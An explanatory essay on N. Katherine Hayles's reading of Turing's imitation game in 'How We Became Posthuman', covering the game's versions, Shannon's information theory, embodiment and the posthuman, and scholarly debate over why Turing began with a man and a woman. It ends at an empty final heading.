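# N. Katherine Hayles's reading of Turing's imitation game in "How We Became Posthuman"

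## What did Turing propose, and why does Hayles begin her book with it?

The imitation game is a test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Most people know the game in a later, simplified form, the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being by text. The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with a four-page prologue about the game. Her reading depends on details of the original rules that the simplified form leaves out.

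### The game and its three versions

Turing starts with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would need definitions of "machine" and "think". He says that taking those from ordinary usage would mean settling the question by something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. So he asks instead how well a machine could do in a certain guessing game.

The first version of Turing's game involves three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. C knows the two players only as X and Y and must work out which is the man and which is the woman by asking them questions. A tries to mislead C, while B tries to help. In Turing's sample question, C asks X how long his or her hair is. If X is the man, he might answer that his hair is shingled (a short, tapered women's cut of the 1920s) and that the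 longest strands are about nine inches. Turing thinks the woman's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C shouldn't listen to the other player, but this doesn't help her, since the man can type the same thing.

The players write their answers or, better, type them, so that their voices don't give them away. Turing's ideal is a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends text down a wire to another room, but a go-between can instead repeat the questions and answers. This also stops C from seeing or touching anyone, which Turing considers a merit once a machine joins in, because he wants to examine intellectual abilities apart from physical ones. He sees little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Hayles's complaint about the body starts from this exclusion of it.

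In the second version, a machine takes the part of A, and Turing asks whether C will go wrong as often as C did with the man and the woman. If interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in 35 percent of many rounds, a machine that misleads them equally often has done as well as the man did. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, stresses that the game between the man and the woman supplies the baseline for scoring the machine. Turing does not mention replacing B here, so on a literal reading the woman is still playing. He also does not say whether C still believes the task is to find her.

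The third version comes eight pages later. Turing first explains that digital computers are universal, meaning that a single one, with enough storage and speed and the right programme, can mimic any machine that works in distinct steps. He can therefore ask about just one computer, and whether it could be enlarged, sped up and programmed to play A's part satisfactorily, with a man as B. The woman is no longer in the game, and Turing does not comment on the change.

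| Version | Player A | Player B | Player C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A man, who tries to mislead C | A woman, who tries to help C | An interrogator of either sex |
| Second | A machine, in the man's place | The woman, on a literal reading | The interrogator |
| Third | A digital computer | A man | The interrogator |

Turing also believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. That capacity is around 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times what he gave for the computer then running at Manchester.

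A machine fulfils Turing's 70 per cent prediction if it fools C in three games out of ten, and C could be right half the time by tossing a coin. The figure is a forecast, not a pass mark. The standard Turing set when he introduced the machine was the comparison with the man. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

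Copeland argues that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. He cites an objection that Turing himself raises and calls very strong, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could lose the game, so failure would settle little, though success might be enough to show thinking. Hayles is blunter when she retells the rules. If you can't tell the intelligent machine from the intelligent human, she writes, your failure "proves, Turing argued, that machines can think". Turing's own wording is more guarded. He calls the original question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offers the game as a replacement for it.

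### Hayles and the body that information lost

Hayles trained as a chemist before she turned to literature, and she was a professor of English at the University of California, Los Angeles, when the book came out. She traces the project to a passage in *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a robot surgeon strips away a patient's brain layer by layer, reading the information in each layer and copying it into a computer. The skull ends up empty, and the patient wakes inside the machine with his consciousness unchanged. Hayles describes this as a roboticist's dream that struck her as a nightmare. She wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could suppose that a mind would come through such a move unchanged, as if the body had contributed nothing to it. She then noticed the same assumption in the transporter beam of *Star Trek* and in a 1950s proposal by the mathematician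 Norbert Wiener that one could, in theory, telegraph a human being.

Her answer, after six years of research, is mostly a history of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals, people and machines. The field is named after the Greek word for "steersman". Its central idea is the feedback loop, in which a system uses information about its own state to correct itself. A body that overheats sweats until it cools, and a governor on a steam engine similarly holds the speed steady. In the 1940s and 1950s Wiener, the engineer Claude Shannon, the mathematician John von Neumann, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and dozens of others worked out the shared theory at the Macy conferences, a series of meetings that the Josiah Macy Foundation paid for. In Hayles's account, the conferences produced a new view of human beings as information processors essentially similar to intelligent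 machines.

The piece that matters most to Hayles is Shannon's 1948 definition of information as a function of probabilities: roughly, the less predictable a message is, the more information it carries. The definition leaves out both the message's meaning and its medium, so the same mathematics applies to ink on paper and to pulses in a telegraph wire. The British researcher Donald MacKay proposed a rival definition that tied information to the change it makes in the receiver's mind, which would have included meaning. But nobody at the time could measure that change, and Shannon's definition, which engineers could use, became the standard.

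Hayles accepts the mathematics, and she notes that Shannon often warned people against applying it to communication in general. She objects to the conclusion others later drew, that because one can describe a pattern without mentioning its medium, the pattern is separate from the medium and more important than it. She points out that information always needs a medium, such as a printed page or a cathode ray tube. She also insists that the outcome was not inevitable. Particular people made choices at particular meetings, and she cites MacKay's defeat as evidence that they could have chosen otherwise.

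The book follows this history through three periods. From 1945 to about 1960, the main concern was homeostasis, the way a system keeps itself steady. From 1960 to 1980, it was reflexivity, as researchers such as Heinz von Foerster, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what happens when the observer is part of the system being observed. The third period, from 1980, leads to artificial life, a field in which researchers write programs that evolve "creatures" made of computer code. Some of these researchers hold that the creatures are alive.

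Hayles gives each period a chapter on the science, one on its applications and one on fiction. The fiction runs from Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952) through Philip K. Dick's books of the 1960s to *Snow Crash*. She sums up the book as three connected stories: how information "lost its body"; how the cyborg, part organism and part machine, became both a technical object and a cultural icon after the Second World War; and how the idea of the human is giving way to that of the posthuman.

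### What "posthuman" means here

That last story depends on Hayles's distinction between embodiment and "the body". Embodiment means having, and acting through, a particular body in a particular setting, while "the body" is always an idealised norm. Her example is a positron-emission scan, which averages many data points into a standardised image. That image is a body in her sense. Embodiment belongs to the person in the scanner, whose physiology, culture, place and time no average captures.

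The liberal subject is the Enlightenment picture of a person as a self-contained individual with reason and free will. Hayles takes her version from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Hobbes and Locke an individual who owns himself and his abilities and owes society nothing for them. This individual has a body, much as he has property, but identifies himself with his mind. Hayles thinks this is how the liberal subject came to be treated as universal, since a description that leaves out the body also leaves out sex, race and ethnicity. As feminist critics had already pointed out, the figure was in practice a white European man.

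Hayles uses "posthuman" for the view of the human that replaces the liberal subject once people understand themselves as joined to intelligent machines. On this view, a self is a collection of parts with shifting boundaries, and conscious will controls much less than people suppose. She illustrates this partly with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on large ships. The crew, charts and instruments together work out where the ship is, so the thinking belongs to the whole system rather than to any single sailor. Hayles says that even a biologically unaltered human can count as posthuman, because the word describes how people conceive of themselves.

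In her conclusion, Hayles writes that the posthuman marks the end of "a certain conception of the human", not of humanity itself. That conception perhaps only ever fitted people with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as fully autonomous. Nor does "posthuman" have to mean leaving the body, as Moravec hopes to do. Hayles thinks that Moravec, for all his futurism, has kept the liberal subject and given it more power, because his "you" chooses to move into a computer and gains immortality by technical mastery. She would prefer a version of the posthuman that accepts that human beings are finite and depend on a material world.

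Hayles's use of "posthuman" can still confuse readers, because the word covers both the outlook she fears and the one she hopes for, and only the context shows which she means. For example, the first assumption she lists for the posthuman view is that informational pattern matters more than material form, which is the idea she wrote the book to contest.

### Why the book opens with Turing

Turing is a surprising choice for an opening, since no chapter title mentions him and he is not among the four people Hayles names when she introduces the Macy conferences, but his game gives her a scene. She begins, "You are alone in the room," and puts the reader in C's chair, in front of two flickering computer terminals (her update of Turing's teleprinter). The scene contains her three stories in miniature. Words arrive without the bodies that produced them, a person is linked to others through a machine,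 and it is unclear who, or what, is doing the thinking.

The game also gives Hayles a starting point for her history. She places it at "the inaugural moment of the computer age" and connects it to Moravec's scenario of transferring a mind into a computer, which she calls the logical successor to the Turing test. Turing's test was meant to show that a machine can think, and Moravec's scenario that a machine can house a human consciousness. Hayles ends the prologue by telling readers that, whatever they decide about the hidden players, they have "already become posthuman", because sitting down at the terminals has made them part of a circuit of people and machines.

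Hayles says that Turing's set-up turns intelligence into the handling of symbols and so brings about an "erasure of embodiment". On gender, she argues that Turing reopened the question of who can think, along with the question of what can think, by beginning with a man and a woman.

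## Did the imitation game take the body out of intelligence?

Hayles objects that once intelligence is just the handling of symbols, it is no longer something people do with their bodies in a world they live in. Her complaint goes beyond the fact that the players sit in another room, where nobody sees their bodies. She links Turing's game to the mathematical theory of information and to Moravec's scenario, and treats the three as one progression.

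### From a coin toss to an uploaded mind

Suppose a friend tosses a coin in the next room and signals the result by an agreed code, using either a lamp (red for heads, green for tails) or knocks on the wall (once for heads, twice for tails). In Claude Shannon's theory, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. For a fair coin, *p* is ½, so the message carries one bit. If the coin is loaded and lands heads nine times in ten, news of heads carries only about 0.15 bits and news of tails about 3.3. Only the probability enters the formula, so the amount of information doesn't depend on whether the message arrives as light or sound, or on what is at stake in the toss.

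Norbert Wiener published much the same definition in the same year. Hayles says that from there it was "a small step" to picturing information as a bodiless fluid that can flow from one material to another without losing its meaning or form. She objects to this picture, and the coin toss supports her, because the mathematics doesn't imply it. The lamp and the knocks carry the same amount of information, but they carry the same message only because two people agreed on a code and the one receiving it can see and hear. A deaf friend would get nothing from the knocks. Shannon also took the carrier into account, since much of his theory concerns how noise on a line limits the rate at which messages get through.

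Moravec's robot surgeon scenario depends on that picture. If a person is a pattern of information, and a pattern can change carriers, then a person can move from a brain into a computer. Hayles names this the "Moravec test" and calls it the logical successor to Turing's, but it follows from Turing's test only rather loosely. A machine that wins the imitation game has passed for a human being without becoming any particular person. Moravec's conclusion also requires that a person is nothing more than the pattern, and that consciousness goes wherever the pattern goes. Turing argued for neither in 1950. He granted that consciousness was somewhat mysterious and thought he could answer his own question without solving that mystery. He also expected to get a thinking machine by teaching a new one, whereas Moravec wants to copy a mind that already exists. Hayles's claim is easier to defend if "successor"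 means only that Moravec inherited an attitude from Turing.

Her own position is more modest than the word "erasure" suggests. She thinks that thought depends "for its specificities on the embodied form enacting it". Something with a very different body might well think, but differently. She doesn't think that having a body is what separates thinking humans from unthinking machines. Turing could have accepted or rejected her position, and his writings contain evidence for both.

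### What Turing set aside

Turing wanted a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities partly to be fair. He didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but C can't ask for a demonstration. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, similarly explains that the text-only link was supposed to separate what Turing thought relevant to intelligence from faculties that involve the senses and physical action. Hodges adds that Turing was probably less certain about this distinction than about anything else in the paper, and that it has drawn the most criticism.

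A passage that Hayles doesn't use in her prologue supports her reading better. In it, Turing discusses the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished. Turing says people often attach importance to the fact that modern computers and the nervous system are both electrical, and he calls this a superstition. He argues that Babbage's machine would have been entirely mechanical and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, so electricity can't matter in theory. He says that anyone comparing brains with computers should look for "mathematical analogies of function". Here Turing does treat the material as irrelevant, and he is discussing thinking machinery itself rather than how to run a guessing game fairly.

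Turing reasons similarly about the objection that nerves work continuously while a digital computer moves in separate steps. He takes the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also works continuously and gives a slightly inexact answer when asked for the value of π. A digital computer couldn't predict that answer, but it could pick at random from 3.12 to 3.16, choosing 3.14 a little over half the time, and C would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. They differ physically, but under the rules of the game C can't take advantage of the difference. Hayles compares the test to a magic trick, in which the audience accepts the decisive assumption early on. The π example fits her description well, because the rules hide a physical difference and Turing then treats C's inability to detect it as a reason to disregard it.

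### How a machine would learn to talk

Turing's attitude to the body looks different when he asks how a machine could come to play the game. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he considered tasks for a thinking machine, including chess, code-breaking and learning languages. He thought learning languages was the most human of these, but that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. He had also considered a whole artificial man, with cameras, microphones and wheels, that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He judged this too slow and impractical, so he proposed to see how far one could get with a "brain" that had more or less no body. Hayles could cite this decision in her favour, but Turing made it for practical reasons, after conceding much of her point, that people learn language as creatures who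 see and move about.

Two years later Turing made conversation the test. Bernardo Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, traces the change to arguments Turing had in 1949, notably with the philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Until then Turing had mostly used chess as his example, but a game with fixed rules didn't impress his critics, and Jefferson wanted a machine that could write a sonnet and feel its significance. If Gonçalves is right, Turing chose typed conversation because he accepted his opponents' view that language was the mark of thought, not because he wanted to get rid of the body. He then also had to face the difficulty he had noticed in 1948.

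At the end of the 1950 paper, Turing suggests two ways to begin developing machine intelligence. One is to work on something abstract, like chess. The other is to give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He doesn't know which is right and thinks people should try both.

The second suggestion belongs to Turing's larger plan to program a child's mind and educate it, which he thought would be easier than programming an adult's. He compares the child's brain to a notebook fresh from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The image leaves out the child's body. Turing says the child machine would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Even if engineers fixed all this, he says, the other children at school would make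 fun of it. But he wasn't much worried about legs and eyes. He cites Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

Keller is an awkward example for Turing. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her palm, and Keller grasped what "water" meant while water from a pump ran over her other hand. She could touch, smell and taste, and she walked about a house full of objects. Her education shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but we can infer very little from it about a learner with no body.

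Turing seems to have known that a player's senses would affect what the player typed. When he repeats his figure of 10⁹ binary digits for the machine's storage, he adds that this should be enough "at any rate against a blind man". He believed that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions. The qualification makes sense if a sighted opponent could draw on a lifetime of visual memories that the machine would have to match. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player takes about 30 seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred. A fast computer would have to fake that slowness. Typing hides the players' bodies from the interrogator, but the interrogator can still ask what a wet dog smells like and notice how long the answer takes.

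### Judging and learning are different things

The text-only rule is about how C judges the machine, while the sense organs and the schooling are about how the machine learns. A medical school can set a written exam without supposing that anyone learns surgery from books alone. Turing compares his game to a viva voce, an oral exam that tests whether a candidate understands the subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". If erasing the body means keeping it out of the judging, then Turing did erase it, and said so. But Hayles makes a stronger claim, about what intelligence is, and a rule about judging can't establish that by itself.

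The imitation game could take the body out of intelligence if it defined intelligence, and Hayles comes close to presenting it as a definition when she treats it as proof that machines can think. Turing was only replacing the question of whether machines can think, and he conceded that people would disagree about whether the replacement was appropriate. He isn't perfectly consistent, since he also calls the game "our criterion for 'thinking'". That gives Hayles's reading some support, although Copeland points out that a criterion isn't a definition.

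Turing may even have cared how a machine came by its answers. Gonçalves (2025) takes this view in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, citing a 1951 radio talk in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically took on a form someone had planned in advance would be a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as putting a man inside. Gonçalves concludes that a machine built specifically to pass doesn't qualify for the test. This seems too strong for the 1950 paper, where Turing describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. C, at the teleprinter, also has no way to check how a player was educated.

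The Babbage passage keeps the larger version of Hayles's claim plausible. If a machine did learn English with cameras and wheels, the result on Turing's view would be a program that any other computer with enough storage and speed could run, including one with no cameras or wheels. Hodges says that this is why Turing put all his emphasis on software and never tried to engineer an object resembling a brain. On this view, the body would have helped the machine learn but would not be needed afterward. Hayles thinks the body continues to shape thought for as long as the thinking lasts. The imitation game doesn't settle this disagreement.

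### Did Turing leave the body out of his own work?

Patricia Fancher (2014), in *Chiasmic Rhetoric*, a dissertation on Turing's life and writing, rejects the idea that he disembodied intelligence. She shows that the charge is much older than Hayles's book. Jefferson said in 1949 that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, and Fancher reads him as defending an intelligence rooted in human bodies and emotions. Later critics include Jay David Bolter, who argued in *Turing's Man* that Turing's work encouraged people to understand themselves as digital computers, and the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who thought universal computation made the particulars of bodies and machines irrelevant. Fancher accepts much of this as a description of computing in general but thinks it is wrong about Turing.

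Fancher draws some of her evidence from the theoretical machine that Turing described in 1936. Turing based its operations on what a person does when calculating by hand, and Fancher argues that his own experience of calculation went into the design. Hodges similarly traces the squares on the machine's tape to the squares in a child's exercise book. Fancher also finds the 1950 paper full of domestic life. To explain a stored instruction, Turing has a mother put up a notice reminding her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's for her shoes. Fancher points out that computers have bodies too, though nothing like ours.

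This is a persuasive account of where Turing's ideas came from, but it is less effective as a reply to Hayles. A man can get the idea for a machine from the movements of his own hand and still design one that doesn't need hands. Calling the hardware a body also makes the point too easy to prove, because everything that computes is made of something. Hayles herself insists that information always needs a medium.

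Fancher also relies on Turing's list of things that sceptics say a machine will never do, which includes falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. She misreads it as a list of things that he counted as intelligence, though he thought that any attempt to make a machine enjoy strawberries would be "idiotic". She would have done better to cite his next remark, that the inability matters because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of real friendliness between a human being and a machine. Turing evidently saw that creatures who can't share a pleasure will have trouble sharing other things, which is close to what Hayles believes.

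### What early reviewers doubted

Hayles's first reviewers mostly liked her history but had more doubts about her alternative to the bodiless mind. Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, found her account of how information lost its body persuasive, but thought she had brought back the dualism she was attacking. Weiss argues that Hayles repeatedly describes embodiment as noisy, unruly and resistant, and pattern as abstract, which makes them look like two separate kinds of thing again. She also says that Hayles uses "body", "embodiment", "flesh" and "materiality" more or less interchangeably, after carefully distinguishing the first two.

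The charge of dualism has a decent answer. One can distinguish the shape of a coin from its metal without supposing that the shape could exist on its own. On the reading in *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, a chapter of the book *Humanesis*, Hayles thinks of information and embodiment in this way, as different in concept but never found apart. Weiss himself reports her warning that her distinctions are only aids to thinking about things that constantly interact. His harder question for Hayles, who welcomes closer connections between people and machines, is what would stop people from losing their sense of being embodied as they add one device after another. As far as Weiss can see, she relies on the body's own resistance.

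Murphy, in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, is more convinced by Hayles's alternative to what he calls "dangerous fantasies of disembodiment". His main complaint is that embodiment remains a rather isolated idea in the book, with little sustained attention to race or gender. The criticism is fair, because on Hayles's own definition embodiment always belongs to a particular person. She could reply that she criticises the liberal subject for leaving out those differences, and Murphy does credit her with tracing the gender politics of Philip K. Dick's novels. He asks what her hopeful version of the posthuman would mean for people whose bodies others already treat as different.

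### Did the test set the agenda for AI?

Hayles also claims that the Turing test "was to set the agenda for artificial intelligence for the next ..." (from 1950 to about 1980), as researchers repeated the erasure of embodiment "again and again".

Hardly anyone was running Turing tests in those years. According to Gonçalves, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI research, never considered holding one. They took Turing's proposal as a definition of their problem, which was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In 1967 Minsky praised Turing's paper for its replies to objections. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum called people's conversations with ELIZA, his simple chatbot, a "striking form of Turing's test", but regular contests began only in the early 1990s, when the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner offered a prize. A program called PC Therapist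 won the first three. Minsky was so annoyed that in 1995 he urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". Gonçalves also cites the philosopher Blay Whitby, who thought that the test had inspired research in the early 1950s but soon became a distraction.

Hayles's sentence is therefore wrong as a claim about what researchers did. It is more accurate as a claim about how they conceived of intelligence, though even here the game is only one possible source of their view. McCarthy and Minsky's definition doesn't mention bodies, but it doesn't exclude them, since walking across a room is behaviour too. Between 1966 and 1972 a team at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot with wheels and a camera, which planned its movements by reasoning with logical symbols. Although Shakey had a body, its designers still treated thinking as symbol handling. Hayles describes this attitude, but the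 imitation game isn't needed to explain it, because the researchers were working with computers, which handle symbols.

Turing's paper could still have pushed the field towards minds without bodies. If it did, the pages on computers probably had more influence than those on the game. By Gonçalves's count, the paper has a little over three pages proposing the game and six on digital computers and their universality.

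## Why does the game start with a man and a woman?

In his 1983 biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, Andrew Hodges calls the game with the man and the woman a "red herring" and one of the few passages in Turing's paper that aren't perfectly clear. In his view, a man who successfully imitated a woman's answers wouldn't prove anything, because being a woman depends on facts that no string of symbols can supply. Thinking is different, because a machine that gives intelligent answers is arguably intelligent.

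This makes a good deal of sense. A man who wins the game has shown that he is good at pretending to be a woman. The philosopher Amy Kind, in *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, grants that simulating intelligence might be enough to be intelligent, but that simulating a woman doesn't seem enough to be one.

### Hayles's reply to Hodges

Hayles credits Carol Wald, who wrote a dissertation on gender and artificial intelligence, with pointing out Hodges's dismissal to her. Hayles first replies that Turing never presents the man and the woman as a counterexample. He describes their game and then puts a machine into it, and she takes the symmetry as a sign that both cases "are meant to prove the same thing". She asks what the interrogator's failure to tell woman from man proves, if failure to tell human from machine proves that machines can think.

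Hayles's answer depends on a distinction between two bodies. The enacted body is the flesh-and-blood body on one side of the screen, and the represented body is the one a reader infers from the words on the screen. Suppose the interrogator, C, asks X about hair, and X types Turing's sample answer, that it is shingled and the longest strands are about nine inches long. C pictures a woman and announces that X is the woman. If X is the man, the represented body doesn't match the enacted body of the person typing.

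Now suppose that X is the woman and her hair really is shingled. She types the same sentence and C gives the same verdict, this time correctly. In Hayles's terms, C has reunited the two bodies "into a single gender identity". But C read identical words in both rounds, so the words alone can't have tied the description to the right person, and C had to guess. This is why Hayles thinks a correct guess changes so little, since the possibility of a wrong one shows that the match between the bodies is "a contingent production" rather than a fact of nature.

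The body C infers from a player's answers can differ from the player's actual body even when nobody lies. Kind imagines a woman player who is five foot ten, has very short hair or drives racing cars. If she answers truthfully, as Turing recommends, C may well decide that she is the man.

Hayles then argues that asking "what can think" also changes the terms of "who can think". The liberal subject was supposed to be a single, self-contained person, but C can no longer assume that the person presented in the words is the person typing them. Hayles interprets Hodges's claim that the gender game is a red herring as an attempt to protect human identity from this change, and accuses him of being willing to do "violence upon the text". She agrees with him that embodiment matters, but denies that it determines a person's gender.

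The distinction between the bodies is useful, but Hayles makes the gap between them sound newer than it is. She says that their match is "no longer a natural inevitability", yet readers had been inferring bodies from writing for centuries. When Mary Ann Evans began publishing fiction as George Eliot in the 1850s, many people took the author for a clergyman. A wrong guess also shows only that the guesser was wrong. The man doesn't become a woman by deceiving C, just as Evans didn't become a clergyman when readers took her for one. To argue that a mistake about someone's identity can change that identity, Hayles would need to show that gender consists at least partly in how people perform it and how others read it. Judith Butler had argued something like this in *Gender Trouble* (1990), but in the prologue Hayles only asserts that Hodges is wrong.

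### Saying, doing and the magic trick

Hayles relies on Hodges's biography even while she disputes it. Hodges thought Turing was blind to the difference between saying and doing. However clever people are, what they can say about sex, politics or secrets depends on what others allow them to do. Hodges suggests that a machine communicating only by teleprinter was like an ideal for Turing's own life, in which the world would leave him alone in a room to deal with it by rational argument. He calls this the embodiment of "a perfect J. S. Mill liberal".

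Hayles praises the insight, which gives her a single image of the liberal subject. She then turns to Turing's 1952 conviction over a homosexual relationship and the hormone treatment he underwent. For Hayles, this showed that doing mattered more than saying, because the state could enforce its will on his body whatever he argued. She therefore sees the teleprinter link both as the liberal subject's dream of being left alone with his reason and as a device that unsettles that subject. Both readings could be true if Turing wanted the first and produced the second without intending to.

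At the end of the prologue, Hayles compares the test to a magic trick whose decisive move comes before the interrogator, C, has asked anything. She says that C has joined the circuit and become posthuman by sitting down at the terminals, "no matter what identifications you assign" to the hidden players.

That conclusion does not depend on gender. C would be part of the same circuit if the hidden players were two men and C had to say which was taller. Fancher remarks that Hayles leaves the question of gender unanswered, and the magic trick helps explain why, since it works equally well without a woman.

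### Counterexample, parallel or baseline?

Hayles also blends versions of the game that Turing kept distinct. She describes one version about telling a man from a woman and another about telling a human from a machine. But in Turing's second version, the machine replaces the man and, on a literal reading, the woman stays. Hayles writes that "his/her/its" best strategy for helping C may be to tell the truth, but the helper is human in all three versions. The machine plays the deceiver in the two versions that include it.

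Hayles asks what C's failure to tell the man from the woman proves, but Turing draws no conclusion from it. He uses it only as the baseline for scoring the machine. The man and the woman are therefore neither the counterexample that Hodges describes nor the second proof that Hayles looks for. This doesn't explain why Turing chose a man and a woman.

On the standard view, Turing had no important reason for starting with a man and a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* introduces the game with a person, a machine and an interrogator, and Kind quotes the cognitive scientist Robert French as finding "essentially universal agreement" that the original adds nothing of substance. As textual support, she cites Turing's assumption that the machine's best strategy is to give answers "that would naturally be given by a man". If the machine were posing as a woman, one would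 expect Turing to mention a woman's answers. This isn't decisive, because writers in 1950 often used "man" for any human being. But the standard view also fits the third version, in which a man plays B and there is no woman to imitate.

A minority of philosophers think that the machine should pose as a woman. Kind quotes Saul Traiger's argument that replacing one player with another presupposes that the game stays the same. The interrogator would then still be looking for the woman, and might not know that a machine was playing.

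Susan Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, argues that Turing described two tests that can give different results. In the one she prefers, the interrogator, C, tries to identify the woman in many rounds where a man pretends to be a woman and in many others where a machine does. If C mistakes the man for the woman in 20 rounds out of 100, and the machine in 25 out of 100, the machine has done better than the man, and nobody has had to judge whether its answers resemble his. In the usual Turing test, the machine is compared directly with the human player and can at best match them.

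Sterrett values the impersonation because a man can't pass as a woman by habit alone. He has to notice the answer that comes naturally to him, suppress it and invent a better one. But Sterrett repeats in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* that "cross-gendering is not essential". The television game *To Tell the Truth*, in which a panel questioned three people who all claimed the same identity, would do as well. In one episode, all three said they were Don Hutchison, a sponge diver from Florida. When a panellist asked one of the impostors about the most dangerous enemy he met underwater, he answered "our carelessness". Pressed to name a living thing, he mentioned sharks and barracuda but said that nothing was really dangerous. Three of the four panellists voted for him.

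Sterrett gives Hayles a reason to take the first version of the game seriously. But if a sponge diver can replace the woman, the game's value doesn't come from gender. Sterrett also says she isn't claiming to know which test Turing meant.

Kind thinks the choice of a man and a woman did matter, mostly for the worse. In 1950 people generally took sex to be binary and fixed. She argues that a test modelled on it encouraged philosophers to think of intelligence as something a machine either has or lacks. People usually treat animal intelligence as a matter of degree. When Koko, a gorilla who learned sign language, scored between 70 and 95 on IQ tests, people discussed how intelligent she was. Kind suggests that a game about nationality would have been less misleading, since someone who isn't American could be Canadian, Mexican or Korean. She adds that questions about hair draw attention to superficial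 signs, and that a man posing as a woman makes the machine look like a fraud too.

This is hard to establish as a historical claim. Kind shows that most philosophers left the man and the woman out of their accounts of the game, so it isn't obvious how the comparison could have misled them. Turing's scoring also allows for degrees, because it counts how often the interrogator guesses wrong, and he devoted about a quarter of the paper to machines that learn. Kind also concedes that any imitation game would have raised the worry about pretence.

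Her point about stereotypes is stronger, and it counts against Hayles. To win, both players have to write the way C expects a woman to write, which puts the racing driver at a disadvantage. The game therefore ties gender more closely to convention, even if it also loosens gender's tie to the body, as Hayles believes.

### The neurosurgeon and the tortoise

Gonçalves gives the best historical explanation of the man and the woman, tracing them to Geoffrey Jefferson. In a London lecture on 9 June 1949, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", Jefferson argued that nobody could explain animals or people by studying nerves in isolation, because hormones and emotion affect them so much. Sex hormones, he said, "introduce peculiarities of behaviour often as inexplicable as they are impressive".

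Jefferson's example was a mechanical tortoise of the kind the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had proposed. An engineer could make it avoid bright light, cold and damp, and appear frightened of loud noises, and a good demonstrator might persuade credulous people that it was a real tortoise. But Jefferson imagined that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

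Gonçalves argues that Turing designed the imitation game partly as a reply to Jefferson. Jefferson's lecture had also discussed Descartes, who proposed telling people from machines by talking to them. Descartes's test had one examiner and one contestant, and Turing added player B. Gonçalves compares B to the real tortoise, a genuine specimen that sits beside the imitation and could expose it. Replying to Jefferson would also explain why Turing begins without a machine. If a man can write as a woman well enough to mislead C, he can imitate her behaviour, at least in writing, without her hormones. Turing then gives the same task to the machine, which has no hormones at all.

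There is some evidence for this. Turing owned a copy of the lecture, and in the 1950 paper he quotes Jefferson's demand that a thinking machine be "charmed by sex". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, adds that player B appears only in the 1950 test, not in those Turing described in 1948, 1951 and 1952. He knows of just one other text in which Turing connects machine intelligence with sex, and it also mentions Jefferson. In this letter from early 1952, when the police were already investigating him, Turing complained that Jefferson had been disappointing in a radio discussion. He then said he was afraid that people would use this syllogism in future: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

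The case is still an inference from context. Gonçalves acknowledges that Turing never replied to the tortoise example directly. Turing heavily marked two passages in his copy, the one on Descartes and the list of things a machine would have to feel, but not the one about the tortoise. Gonçalves is suitably cautious when he writes that Turing "may have tried to show" that machines could learn any gender, and that the design "may have been an ironic response". He goes too far when he says we can understand Turing's sexuality as proof that Jefferson was wrong, because a man's attraction to men is very weak evidence about whether hormones affect how men and women behave.

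If Gonçalves is right about the lecture, Hodges was wrong to call gender a red herring, and Hayles was right that it belongs to the argument. But this doesn't support her theory of the subject, since Turing could answer Jefferson about hormones without holding any view about the liberal subject or cyborgs. The explanation even creates a difficulty for her, because it implies that Turing brought in gender to show that behaviour Jefferson traced to glands doesn't require them. The gender game would then be another example of the erasure she objects to.

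### Feminist and queer readings

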